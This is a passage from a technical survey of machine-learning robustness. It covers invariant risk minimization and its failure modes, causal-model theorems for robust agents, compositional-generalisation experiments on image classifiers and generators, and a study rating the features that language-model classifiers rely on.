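Here $N(0, \sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to predict $Y$, and the two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least-squares regression in each environment gives these coefficients:

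| Inputs used | Coefficient | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both: on $X_1$ | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both: on $X_2$ | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$, the cause, has the same coefficient in both environments. But ERM on the pooled data gives $0.0625\,X_1 + 0.9375\,X_2$, with mean squared errors of about 0.92 and 0.96 in the two environments. The rule that uses only $X_1$ has errors of 10 and 20. Dropping $X_2$ therefore increases the training error more than tenfold, and it helps only if something interferes with $X_2$. If someone sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, the pooled rule predicts roughly 937,500, while the $X_1$ rule is unaffected.

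Invariant causal prediction fails on this example, because the errors are larger in one environment than in the other and no subset passes the test. IRM asks for less. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$ that uses them. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

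This optimisation has two levels. The inner level requires that no other classifier on the same features does better than $w$ in any environment. The outer level picks the pair $(\Phi, w)$ with the lowest total loss among those that meet this requirement. For the usual losses, the requirement means that the average label for a given output of $\Phi$ is the same in every environment where that output occurs.

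Solving one optimisation problem inside another is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the requirement with a penalty. In this practical version, IRMv1, $\Phi$ outputs the prediction directly and $w$ is just the number 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big|\nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|^2.$$

The gradient shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the classifier isn't optimal there, and the training objective adds a penalty weighted by $\lambda$.

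For the chain, one can see exactly what the penalty allows. With squared error, the gradient for a rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ is proportional to

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2.$$

If this is zero for two different values of $\sigma^2$, both the bracket and $b^2$ must be zero, so $b = 0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1. Setting $a = 0$ gives the rule that always predicts zero, which has a higher loss than $a = 1$. Two environments are therefore enough to find the rule that uses only the cause, $X_1$.

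The general theorem requires more environments. For linear models with $d$ inputs and a representation that keeps $r$ independent directions, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in training carries over to all environments if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training environments. For the chain, that would mean more than three. They could not prove a nonlinear version, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also takes the restriction to linear models as its starting point.

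### Colored MNIST

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for digits 0–4 and 1 for digits 5–9, but they flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green according to its label, but reversed the colour for 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. A rule based only on colour is therefore right for 85% of the training data and 10% of the test data.

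| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on pictures without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM minimised its objective correctly by relying on colour, since colour is the better predictor in training. But if we assume that the relation between core feature and label is the same everywhere, the two environments together contain enough information to reject colour. Under that assumption, ERM's error is a failure of learning, because ERM doesn't use the record of which environment each picture came from.

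The comparison is somewhat biased in IRM's favour. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's training settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on test loss. But the run that achieved the best value of the training objective had a worse test loss than a model that always outputs zero.

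### When a combination is missing from every environment

Both colours occur with both labels in each training environment of Colored MNIST, so no combination is missing. The grid of cows and camels shows why this matters. If half of the pictures show cows and a share $p$ of each species stands on its usual ground, the probability that a picture with grass shows a cow is $p$. If $p$ is 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in another, this probability varies between them, so IRM rejects the ground as a feature.

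Now let $p = 1$ in both countries. Grass then always means "cow", so the classifier "cow if grass" is optimal in both and has zero loss. By IRM's definition it is an invariant predictor, as good as "cow if the animal is a cow". Changing the proportion of cows or adding a hundred more countries with $p = 1$ makes no difference. IRM therefore has no basis for choosing the animal over the ground, and its errors on cows on sand, like ERM's, come from information missing from the training data. In principle, a single country with some cows on sand would be enough to distinguish the two classifiers.

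The Waterbirds dataset with all waterbirds on land removed is a less extreme case. If the remaining data is split into environments with different shares of landbirds on water, the probability that a picture with water shows a waterbird varies between them, so IRM rejects a classifier that uses only the background. However, a rule that labels a picture "waterbird" only if it shows a waterbird on water still fits every training picture, so it passes IRM's test, as does the rule that uses only the bird. IRM restricts which relations may vary between environments, but not how the model combines bird and background, and its prediction for waterbirds on land depends on that combination.

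Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of inputs that the training environments jointly cover. They suggest that a classifier with compositional structure might do better there, and Mahajan and colleagues later took a similar approach with additive energies.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested how much variation IRM needs. They added shortcuts to three text datasets by each of the three causal mechanisms, and trained a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model. At test time they reversed the correlation. IRM beat ERM in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, so the source of the correlation mattered less than whether its strength varied. When they made the two environments identical, IRM did no better than ERM. Even a small difference often helped, and larger ones usually helped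 more. Counterexamples to the shortcuts were present in training, so these results concern rare combinations. (Broader benchmark comparisons have been less favourable to IRM.)

### How many environments IRM needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM in a model where each input mixes core features with $d_e$ "environmental" features. All the features are Gaussian, with opposite means for the two labels. The means of the environmental features vary between environments, but those of the core features do not. Each environment supplies unlimited data, so none of IRM's failures in this model come from small samples.

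If the features mix linearly and there are more than $d_e$ environments, IRM finds the best invariant predictor, except in degenerate cases. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, the solution with the lowest loss uses environmental features.

A small example shows how spurious features can pass IRM's test. Suppose each picture has two background scores, one for the colour of the water and one for the vegetation, each with a variance of 1. In environment A, waterbirds average 3 on the first score and 1 on the second. In environment B, they average 1 and 3. The averages for landbirds are the negatives of these. IRM would reject either score alone, because how strongly it predicts the label differs between environments. But the sum of the scores averages 4 for waterbirds and $-4$ for landbirds in both environments, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both.

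The sum is also a very good predictor, right 99.8% of the time if the labels are balanced. A bird score with averages of $\pm 1$ and a variance of 1 would be right only 84% of the time. IRM would therefore use the sum, which would almost always be wrong in a new environment where the averages for waterbirds are $-1$ and $-3$. A third training environment, with averages of 1 and 1, would have revealed this problem. But photographs can vary in many ways, and few datasets come from that many labelled sources.

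For nonlinear models, the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the core features near the training environments and the same rule as ERM everywhere else. On the training data, it is almost indistinguishable from the best invariant predictor. With 1,000 environmental features, the two can differ on as few as about three training examples in $10^{14}$, and the IRMv1 penalty is also tiny. But in a test environment far enough from the training ones, the predictor applies the ERM rule to nearly every example. If the environmental correlations are strongly reversed there, its error can be above 97%.

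This construction proves that IRM's objective accepts a bad solution, but not that gradient descent would find it. It resembles the counterexamples for combinations outside the affine hull, which also change a model only where there are no training data. Ruling out such counterexamples requires either environments that cover the possible inputs, in which case ERM might do just as well, or a restriction on how the model extrapolates.

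### What the gradient penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem, which affects IRMv1 but not the original two-level objective. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In their example, the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time. The colour disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives each model's output when the digit indicates the label $+1$, for both possible colours:

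| Model | Colour also indicates $+1$ | Colour indicates $-1$ | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original objective | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very strong penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The original objective ignores colour. IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does, although its purpose is to remove such features.

IRMv1 can give zero penalty to a model that isn't invariant because it only checks whether rescaling all the outputs at once would lower the loss. Here, the model isn't invariant because when it outputs 0.96, the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. But its errors for the two colours cancel in the gradient, so the penalty is zero. Adding environments where the colour is more or less reliable doesn't help, because the gradient changes linearly with the colour's reliability, so if it is zero at two levels,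 it is zero at all of them.

All three models in the table still classify by the digit, so the damage affects their confidence but not their accuracy. In neural networks trained on the corresponding pictures, IRMv1 scored about the same as ERM instead of lower.

Small samples also cause problems. When Kamath and colleagues changed the disagreement rates in three environments by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might, the only rule that exactly satisfied the constraint behind IRMv1 was one that always output zero. A moderate penalty allows such deviations, but there is no established way to choose its strength.

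They also show that the original objective identifies the predictors that are invariant everywhere from almost any two environments, if the number of possible inputs is finite and the environments vary smoothly in a certain mathematical sense. However, there can be several such predictors, and the one with the lowest training loss may not be the best in a new environment.

### Risk extrapolation and other repairs

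Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, proposed comparing the losses themselves. Their simpler method, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the environments' average losses. This is meant to prepare the model for shifts in the same direction as those between the training environments, but larger.

In Colored MNIST, the colour disagrees with the label in 20% of the examples in one training environment and 10% in the other. If we weight these environments by 8 and $-7$, which sum to 1, the weighted disagreement rate is $8 \times 0.2 - 7 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, the same as in the test environment. A rule that uses only colour has training errors of 20% and 10%, so the same weights correctly give its test error of 90%. A rule that uses only the digit has an error of 25% in both environments, and its weighted error is also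 25%. A rule with equal losses in the training environments therefore keeps that loss under extrapolation. Ordinary mixtures, whose weights can't be negative, would only cover disagreement rates between 10% and 20%.

Equalising the losses also fixes IRMv1's failure in the two-bit environments. The loss of any fixed rule in these environments changes linearly with the reliability of the colour. A rule with equal losses in two of them therefore has the same loss in all of them, and the best such rule ignores colour.

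But REx does badly when some environments are noisier than others, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. In the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, the causal rule has losses of 10 and 20, while the pooled rule has losses of 0.92 and 0.96. The pooled rule's losses are both lower and closer together, so V-REx selects it, whereas IRM finds the causal rule.

REx doesn't help with missing combinations either. Its negative weights resemble those that recovered the fourth Waterbirds group, but those applied to the log densities of single groups, while REx's apply to whole environments. If no environment contains a waterbird on land, each assigns that group a probability of zero, and so does any weighted sum of the environments.

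*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) addresses classification tasks in which the core features completely determine the label. In such tasks, many rules can be invariant. The paper's method adds an information bottleneck, a constraint that favours representations carrying less information. For example, let the bird score and the background score each be $+1$ or $-1$. The bird score plus half the background score has the right sign for all four Waterbirds groups, but it takes four different values. The bird score alone takes only two, so the constraint favours it. If the data contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal and the ground each take two values, so the constraint favours neither.

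More recent work shows that the benefit of requiring invariance depends on what has to be invariant. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) study a method that trains a network to represent each class compactly and keep the classes apart. On Waterbirds, a network trained this way classified only 10.9% of waterbirds on land correctly. They then required the same coding scheme to be optimal in every environment. They proved that a representation built entirely on an unstable feature can meet this requirement and still get almost every test example wrong, even when all feature combinations occur in training. IRM's condition would exclude that feature whenever its reliability differed between environments, because the condition concerns the label and not just the geometry of the classes.

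Enforcing invariance more strongly can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews as a misleading cue. A mild IRM penalty made the model less sensitive to the names and raised its accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the sensitivity much further, but accuracy fell to 70.4%.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

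IRM tries to obtain robustness from one piece of causal knowledge, which features have a stable relation to the label. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes optimal decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned the causal model of its environment. Here "agent" includes an ordinary classifier, and a causal model is the causal diagram plus the probabilities of each variable given its causes.

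The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's decisions. To see how, suppose an agent has to name the bird in a Waterbirds picture without seeing it, and scores a point if it is right. An experimenter changes every background to land and also, with probability $q$, replaces the bird with a waterbird. Let $P$ be the probability of a waterbird after the change of background alone. The best answer switches from "landbird" to "waterbird" when

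$$q + (1-q)\,P = \tfrac12.$$

If the bird determines the background, changing the background does not change the birds, so $P$ is 23%, the overall share of waterbirds, and the switch comes at $q = 35\%$. If the background instead determines the bird, as a habitat might, $P$ falls to 1.6%, the share of waterbirds among land pictures, and the switch comes at 49%. An agent that switches at the right point in effect has the right arrow in its diagram. Richens and Everitt show that enough such switching points determine every arrow and every probability that matters for the agent's score.

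Real agents aren't optimal, so a second theorem allows for regret, which is how far a decision falls short of the best possible one. When the regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. A third theorem gives the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions under these shifts.

In a single pooled dataset, however large, the joint frequencies of birds and backgrounds don't generally determine the direction of the causal arrow between them. No training method can guarantee good decisions under all these shifts without further assumptions or data from other environments, a problem this report calls a failure of information.

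The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent must do well under every "local" intervention on every variable in the environment, and under every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that doesn't look at the other variables.
- The agent is told which shift has occurred. (This makes the task easier, so the conclusion also holds for agents that have to work it out.)
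- The decision can't affect the environment, as in prediction tasks.
- The best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment.
- A negligible set of finely tuned environments is excluded.

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the agent is robust to every local intervention. A bird classifier that uses only the bird would handle any change of background without representing why birds and backgrounds go together. According to the theorem, the agent's decisions across all the shifts contain the same information as a causal diagram, but this doesn't imply that a network stores one in a recognisable form. Richens and Everitt also list selection bias among the shifts that interventions don't naturally represent.

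Later work addresses some of these points. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that assuming low regret under interventions amounts to assuming a causal world model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes the requirement that regret be low in the worst case and also allows agents that choose at random. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension to decisions that do affect the environment. The results in *What Capable Agents Must Know* still do not extend to counterfactuals, so an agent's decisions under these shifts may not reveal what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

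## Experiments that withhold combinations from image models

Testing whether a trained network handles missing combinations correctly requires pictures of every combination, including those left out of training. Ordinary photo collections rarely have them, so most studies use datasets built by varying a list of known factors. dSprites has flat shapes in every size, orientation and position, Shapes3D shows an object in a coloured room, and MPI3D has photographs of objects mounted on a robotic finger. Researchers train a network on some of the combinations and test it on the rest. Every value of every factor appears in training, so only the combinations are new in the test.

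An early study by Montero and colleagues (2021) examined models designed to learn disentangled representations. According to *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025), the study found that more disentanglement did not necessarily improve performance on new combinations.

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues extended the test to 17 learning methods and more than 2,000 models. The models generally estimated the factors less accurately for withheld combinations, most clearly in the MPI3D photographs. The drop was slight on computer-generated celebrity faces. The models also did fairly well on Shapes3D, perhaps because its floor, walls and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read each colour from a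 fixed spot.

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), Madan, Henry and colleagues kept the number of training images fixed and varied how many combinations of object category and viewpoint the images covered. When the images covered more combinations, accuracy on the withheld combinations rose substantially, while accuracy on the seen ones fell somewhat.

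### The (n, k) design

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) describe each training set by two numbers. Two factors have $n$ values each, and every value appears in training with exactly $k$ partners, so the network sees $nk$ of the $n^2$ combinations. The seen cells follow a cyclic pattern. For three digits and three colours it looks like this:

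| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | seen if k = 1 or 2 | seen if k = 2 | withheld |
| **3** | withheld | seen if k = 1 or 2 | seen if k = 2 |
| **6** | seen if k = 2 | withheld | seen if k = 1 or 2 |

(With $k = 1$, the cells marked "seen if k = 2" are also missing from training.)

Uselis and colleagues' main network was a ResNet-50, a standard residual network, which they trained from random weights with one output for each factor. They used five datasets: hearts of different sizes and orientations from dSprites, objects of different sizes and colours from Shapes3D, coloured handwritten digits, computer-generated animals on various backgrounds from PUG, and irregular shapes that they drew themselves. Within each cell, the pictures also varied in other ways, such as position. They ran a further check on the MPI3D photographs.

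### One partner per value

With $n = 3$ and $k = 1$, accuracy dropped by 60 to 80% on unseen combinations, and quadrupling the training data did not remove the gap. The training sets grew from 7,500 to 30,000 pictures for Shapes3D and the coloured digits, and to as many as 120,000 for the two sets of flat shapes. Uselis and colleagues take this as evidence that more data of the same kind is not enough.

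It is weak evidence about learning, though, because these training sets don't determine the answer for withheld combinations. At $k = 1$, each digit has its own colour, as each animal had its own ground in the grid of cows and camels. Whenever the digit is the first of the three, so is the colour, and the network's digit and colour outputs therefore receive identical labels in training. The two outputs differ only in their random starting weights. If they agree on a picture of a withheld combination, at most one of them can be right, so their average accuracy on such pictures can't exceed 50%. Training on more pictures of the same three combinations doesn't change that.

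### Two partners per value

At $k = 2$, the six seen cells connect all the values, so the grid passes the graph test. If the structure is additive, for example, a blue 0 equals a green 0 minus a green 3 plus a blue 3.

The networks still failed on unseen combinations. With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, they were nearly perfect on the seen combinations, but their accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78% on the unseen ones. In every dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least one factor, by between 3% (orientation of the irregular shapes) and 17% (object colour in Shapes3D).

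A 78% drop leaves digit recognition accuracy at roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from random guessing. This is probably because each colour appears with two of the three digits in training and only with the third in the withheld pictures. A network that uses colour as evidence about the digit therefore counts it against the right answer in every test picture.

If additive structure holds, this is a failure of learning. Additive structure is plausible for coloured digits, since the digit determines where the ink goes and the colour determines its hue. Clean synthetic pictures break one condition of the affine hull theorem, because a red digit has zero probability given the colour blue. But the one-feature assumption leads to the same conclusion. Every colour goes with two digits, so no rule based on colour alone fits the digit labels, which leaves the digit as the only feature that can.

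The MPI3D photographs are a better test of whether more data helps, because Uselis and colleagues varied the number of photographs at $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, where the answer is determined. Adding photographs of the seen combinations did not improve accuracy on the unseen ones.

### What greater coverage changes

Accuracy improved when models saw more combinations. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 training pictures, a ResNet-50 classified 66.0% of unseen combinations correctly when each digit appeared with four colours and each colour with four digits, and 95.1% when each appeared with eight. Under the additive assumption, two partners per value already determine every answer, so the additional combinations supplied no missing information. But they weakened the shortcut of guessing the digit from the colour alone, which is right 25% of the time with four partners and 12.5% with eight.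 This may explain the improvement, since Qiu and colleagues found that networks learn a core feature sooner when the spurious correlation is weaker, but Uselis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Training on most combinations did not always make the network accurate on the rest. On the irregular shapes, it was trained on every value with 13 of its 14 possible partners, but got only 80.1% of the remaining combinations right.

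All these figures somewhat overstate the networks' performance, because Uselis and colleagues chose each network's best checkpoint (its saved state at some point in training) by its accuracy on the test set. They did this to give the models the best possible chance. Failures despite this advantage are more convincing, but the successes are less so, because a developer with no pictures of a missing combination couldn't choose a checkpoint this way.

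### Three phases and linearly factored features

To find out what the networks had learned, Uselis and colleagues examined the features in front of the output layer. They call features linearly factored if each value contributes a fixed vector and the vectors add up:

$$f(\text{blue } 0) = u_{\text{blue}} + u_{0}.$$

They measured how well such sums reproduced the actual features with an $R^2$ score. They also trained a new linear classifier on the same features with pictures of all combinations, including the withheld ones. If this classifier succeeds, the features contain the information about both factors, even if the network's own output layer misuses it. Three phases emerged as coverage rose:

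| Share of combinations seen | Classifier trained on all combinations | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | below 80% | near chance | entangled |
| 25–75% | reaches 100% | 60–80% | linear structure starts to appear |
| Above 75% | 100% | above 90% on most datasets | $R^2$ above 0.8 |

In the middle phase, the features distinguish every digit and every colour, but they are arranged so that a classifier trained on the seen combinations doesn't generalise to the others. The lowest phase combines failures with two different causes. With ten values per factor, 10% coverage means $k = 1$, so the data lack the information, but with PUG's 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, the same coverage means $k = 6$, and the grid is connected.

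Uselis and colleagues also prove that two combinations per value can be enough if the features are linearly factored and the vectors for different values point in sufficiently independent directions. Averaging the features over all pictures of a seen combination removes the other factors and leaves the sum of one digit vector and one colour vector. With $k = 2$, this gives $2n$ equations for $2n$ unknown vectors. One equation is redundant because adding a vector to every digit vector and subtracting it from every colour vector leaves the sums unchanged. Requiring each factor's vectors to sum to zero removes that freedom. The vectors then give the features of every unseen combination, and a linear classifier can separate them all.

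This works because the cyclic pattern links all the values in one ring. But the proof assumes that the features are already linearly factored, for both seen and unseen combinations. The networks trained from scratch had strongly linear features only when their training data covered more than three quarters of the grid, so the theorem explains how a classifier can use such features but not how a network learns them from few combinations.

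In a follow-up paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what must be true of a model's features if linear classifiers trained on them handle every combination. For factors with two values each, they prove that the features must be linearly factored and that the directions for different factors must be at right angles. The proof assumes that classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations all give the same probabilities for every picture. They call this strong assumption an idealisation, and a model can generalise from one particular training set without satisfying it.

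### How far CLIP and DINO get

Large pretrained models might already have features of this kind. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. They left the models' features unchanged, estimated a vector for each value from $k = 2$ combinations, and used the vectors to classify the remaining combinations.

In every dataset, the best model scored above 90% on at least one factor, and all the models scored above 90% on PUG's backgrounds. CLIP was best at colours, and the newer DINOv2 was best at shapes and sizes. No model reached the perfect score that fully factored features would allow.

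Classifiers trained directly on the frozen features also needed broad coverage of the combinations. On the irregular shapes, a small neural network on top of DINOv2 reached 70% accuracy when trained on a quarter of the combinations and 95% when trained on 93% of them. On top of CLIP, accuracy rose from 64% to 84%. All the pretrained models did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. But the experiment withheld combinations only from the classifier, and a model pretrained on web pictures may already have seen some of them.

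The follow-up measured the features of more CLIP and DINO models and of SigLIP, which resembles CLIP. Sums of one vector per value reproduced these features with an $R^2$ of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models whose features were more linear, meaning closer to such sums, were also more accurate on unseen combinations, including after training on only 10% of the grid. This is a correlation across models, and stronger models may be better on both measures for some other reason.

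### Separate networks for separate factors

Much of the difficulty seems to come from making one network recognise several factors. Madan and colleagues compared a shared network that recognised both object and viewpoint with two separate networks, one for each. The shared network did as well or slightly better on seen combinations, but the separate networks did much better on unseen ones, and doubling the shared network's width did not help. Madan and colleagues suggest that a separate network can discard information about the other factor, whereas a shared one has to keep information about both.

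Camposampiero and colleagues confirmed the advantage on a much larger scale. They trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets and graded each test by the number of factor values a test picture must share with its closest training combination. In the hardest setting where every individual value still appeared in training, they reserved some values of every factor and removed all training pictures with two or more reserved values. For example, a model might see large cubes and blue cubes but never large blue cubes.

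Even this setting leaves enough information under the additive assumption, because the training data still include every combination made by changing one factor of a combination without reserved values. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models scored close to 100% when test pictures shared more values with the training data, but still did much worse in the hardest setting. Training for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference.

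Networks with separate weights for each factor beat the best ordinary architecture by 21.38% on average. They also need far more parameters, so Camposampiero and colleagues designed a cheaper version, the Attribute Invariant Network. It has a separate first layer for each factor and passes each layer's output through the same shared network. The table shows the share of withheld pictures for which a model got every factor right:

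| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (puzzle panels) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR (scenes with several objects) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| *Extra parameters* | none | 6.4–16% | 300–600% |

The gains are further evidence that the ordinary networks failed to learn something the data could support. But using separate networks can't replace missing information. At $k = 1$, a separate digit network would still receive labels that fit the colour as well as the digit.

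Camposampiero and colleagues chose their checkpoints by accuracy on held-out pictures of seen combinations, as a developer would have to. The failures therefore don't depend on how Uselis and colleagues selected their checkpoints. But the two studies disagree about pretraining. In the larger study, pretrained models generally did worse than models trained from scratch. The results may differ because Camposampiero and colleagues continued to train the pretrained networks on the new task, while Uselis and colleagues left the features fixed.

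*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) withheld sequences of operations on objects in a grid, such as a rotation followed by a shift. Networks trained from scratch also failed consistently on the withheld sequences.

### Can image generators draw unseen combinations?

A generator takes the factors as input and produces the picture. Farid and colleagues trained generators on four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and size: a large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in only one factor. Under the additive assumption, four is the smallest number of combinations that determines the rest.

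They compared two main designs. DiT starts from random noise and removes it step by step, predicting continuous values. MaskGIT represents a picture as a grid of codes from a fixed list and learns to fill in hidden codes, so each prediction is a choice between categories. A classifier trained on real pictures of all eight combinations checked whether each generated picture had the right shape, colour and size:

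| Generator | Seen combinations | Two factors differ from the large red circle | All three differ (small blue triangle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT (continuous) | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| MaskGIT (discrete) | 85.6% | 52.4% | 0.7% |

MaskGIT and DiT had the same pictures and labels, so the difference in their results must come from the models and their training. If we assume additive structure, MaskGIT's errors are failures of learning. DiT succeeded without an explicit additive rule, though its design may favour an additive solution.

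Changing one component at a time suggested that the type of prediction was the main cause. DiT did well whether or not the encoder that compresses the pictures had been trained to produce discrete codes. A model that fills in hidden parts, as MaskGIT does, but predicts continuous values also did well. Replacing only MaskGIT's choice between categories with a continuous prediction produced most of the improvement. The gap also appeared in generators that build a picture piece by piece in a fixed order. The continuous version drew the small blue triangle correctly 46.9% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the discrete one, so continuous prediction helped but still failed more than half the time.

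The researchers also improved MaskGIT while keeping its discrete codes. They added a second training task, in which the network predicts its own continuous internal features for one part of the picture from those for another. Accuracy on new combinations rose, though not to DiT's level, and the network seemed to handle the factors more separately. When the researchers switched off the neurons most involved in colour, accuracy fell by 38 percentage points on test cases that depended on colour and by only 5 on those that depended on shape. In the standard MaskGIT, the drops were 18 and 15 points.

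DiT's success depended on complete labels. When text prompts replaced the exact factor values, its accuracy on the small blue triangle fell to 48.4%, and when the prompts also left out some factors during training, it fell to 1.6%. In a related test with incomplete labels, a typical error was to draw a similar combination seen in training, such as a large red triangle instead of a large blue one. Missing information is part of the problem, because if a prompt doesn't mention colour, the model has to work out from the pictures alone that colour is a separate factor.

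On Shapes3D, DiT drew every combination correctly, while MaskGIT's accuracy fell to 30% on the combinations furthest from the training data. Both models did worse on real pictures. The researchers had them generate celebrity faces with an unseen combination of sex, hair colour and smile, then found the real photograph most similar to each face. That photograph had the intended combination for 27% of DiT's faces and 21% of MaskGIT's.

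They ran a similar test on driving videos. The training clips showed left turns and straight driving by day, and right turns and straight driving at night. These four combinations connect all the values, because straight driving occurs both by day and at night. The models then had to continue videos of right turns by day and left turns at night. Measured by the same kind of lookup, the continuous model produced the intended combination 47% and 43% of the time, and the discrete model 18% and 14%. Chance was about 17%.

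### From clean grids to web data

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose a few factors, gave each a few values and labelled every picture correctly. They could then count the missing combinations and work out which of them had an answer determined by the training data. Nobody has a complete list of factors for a model trained on web pictures. The experiments show that networks can fail even when the training data determine the answer, but they can't show how often such failures account for errors on ordinary photographs.

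Uselis and colleagues examined how few of the possible combinations appear in a real training set, LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. They made a table of nouns and adjectives and marked which pairs occur together. Most cells were empty, even for common words. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" appeared rarely or never.

The table is only a rough guide to the missing combinations, because it records words, and people often leave out what a picture plainly shows. A photograph of a tiny seat may have a caption that mentions only the seat. A sparse grid can also be connected. If "small" occurs with every noun, and every other adjective occurs with at least one noun, then all the filled cells are connected. If the effects of adjectives and nouns were additive, the filled cells would then determine the empty ones. But the effect of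 an adjective often depends on the noun. Cheese and apples melt differently, so pictures of melted cheese and ordinary apples may not be enough to work out what a melted apple looks like.

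## Experiments with language models and game-playing agents

In August 2026, a researcher trained a language model to tell Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model went by the language and not by whether the passage was code. The training data have the same form as the grid of cows and camels:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | label X | test only |
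| **English** | test only | label Y |

The rules "Spanish means X" and "code means X" both fit every training label, so the failure comes from training data that lacks the information needed to choose between them. The result still shows which rule the model learns, and the researcher repeated the experiment with many other features to find out whether this is predictable.

### A rating for every feature

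The study covered 37 features. Some concern the surface of a text, such as capital letters or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Others concern its content, such as lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim). The features formed 663 usable pairs. The researcher trained on each pair in both directions, for example on Spanish code against English prose and on English code against Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which is small by current standards. Another language model wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes so that the label couldn't be predicted from the topic.

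The researcher compared classifiers made by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, with probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to the unchanged model's internal activations. The researcher averaged these activations over the passage.

Let $D(A,B)$ be the average log-odds with which a classifier sides with feature $A$ over feature $B$ in the two held-out cells. The unit is the nat, and 3 nats correspond to odds of about 20 to 1. The researcher found that one number per feature, its strength $s$, predicts these margins fairly well:

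$$D(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B.$$

The strengths work like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. The formula, with strengths fitted to all other pairs, correctly predicted the winner of a held-out pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

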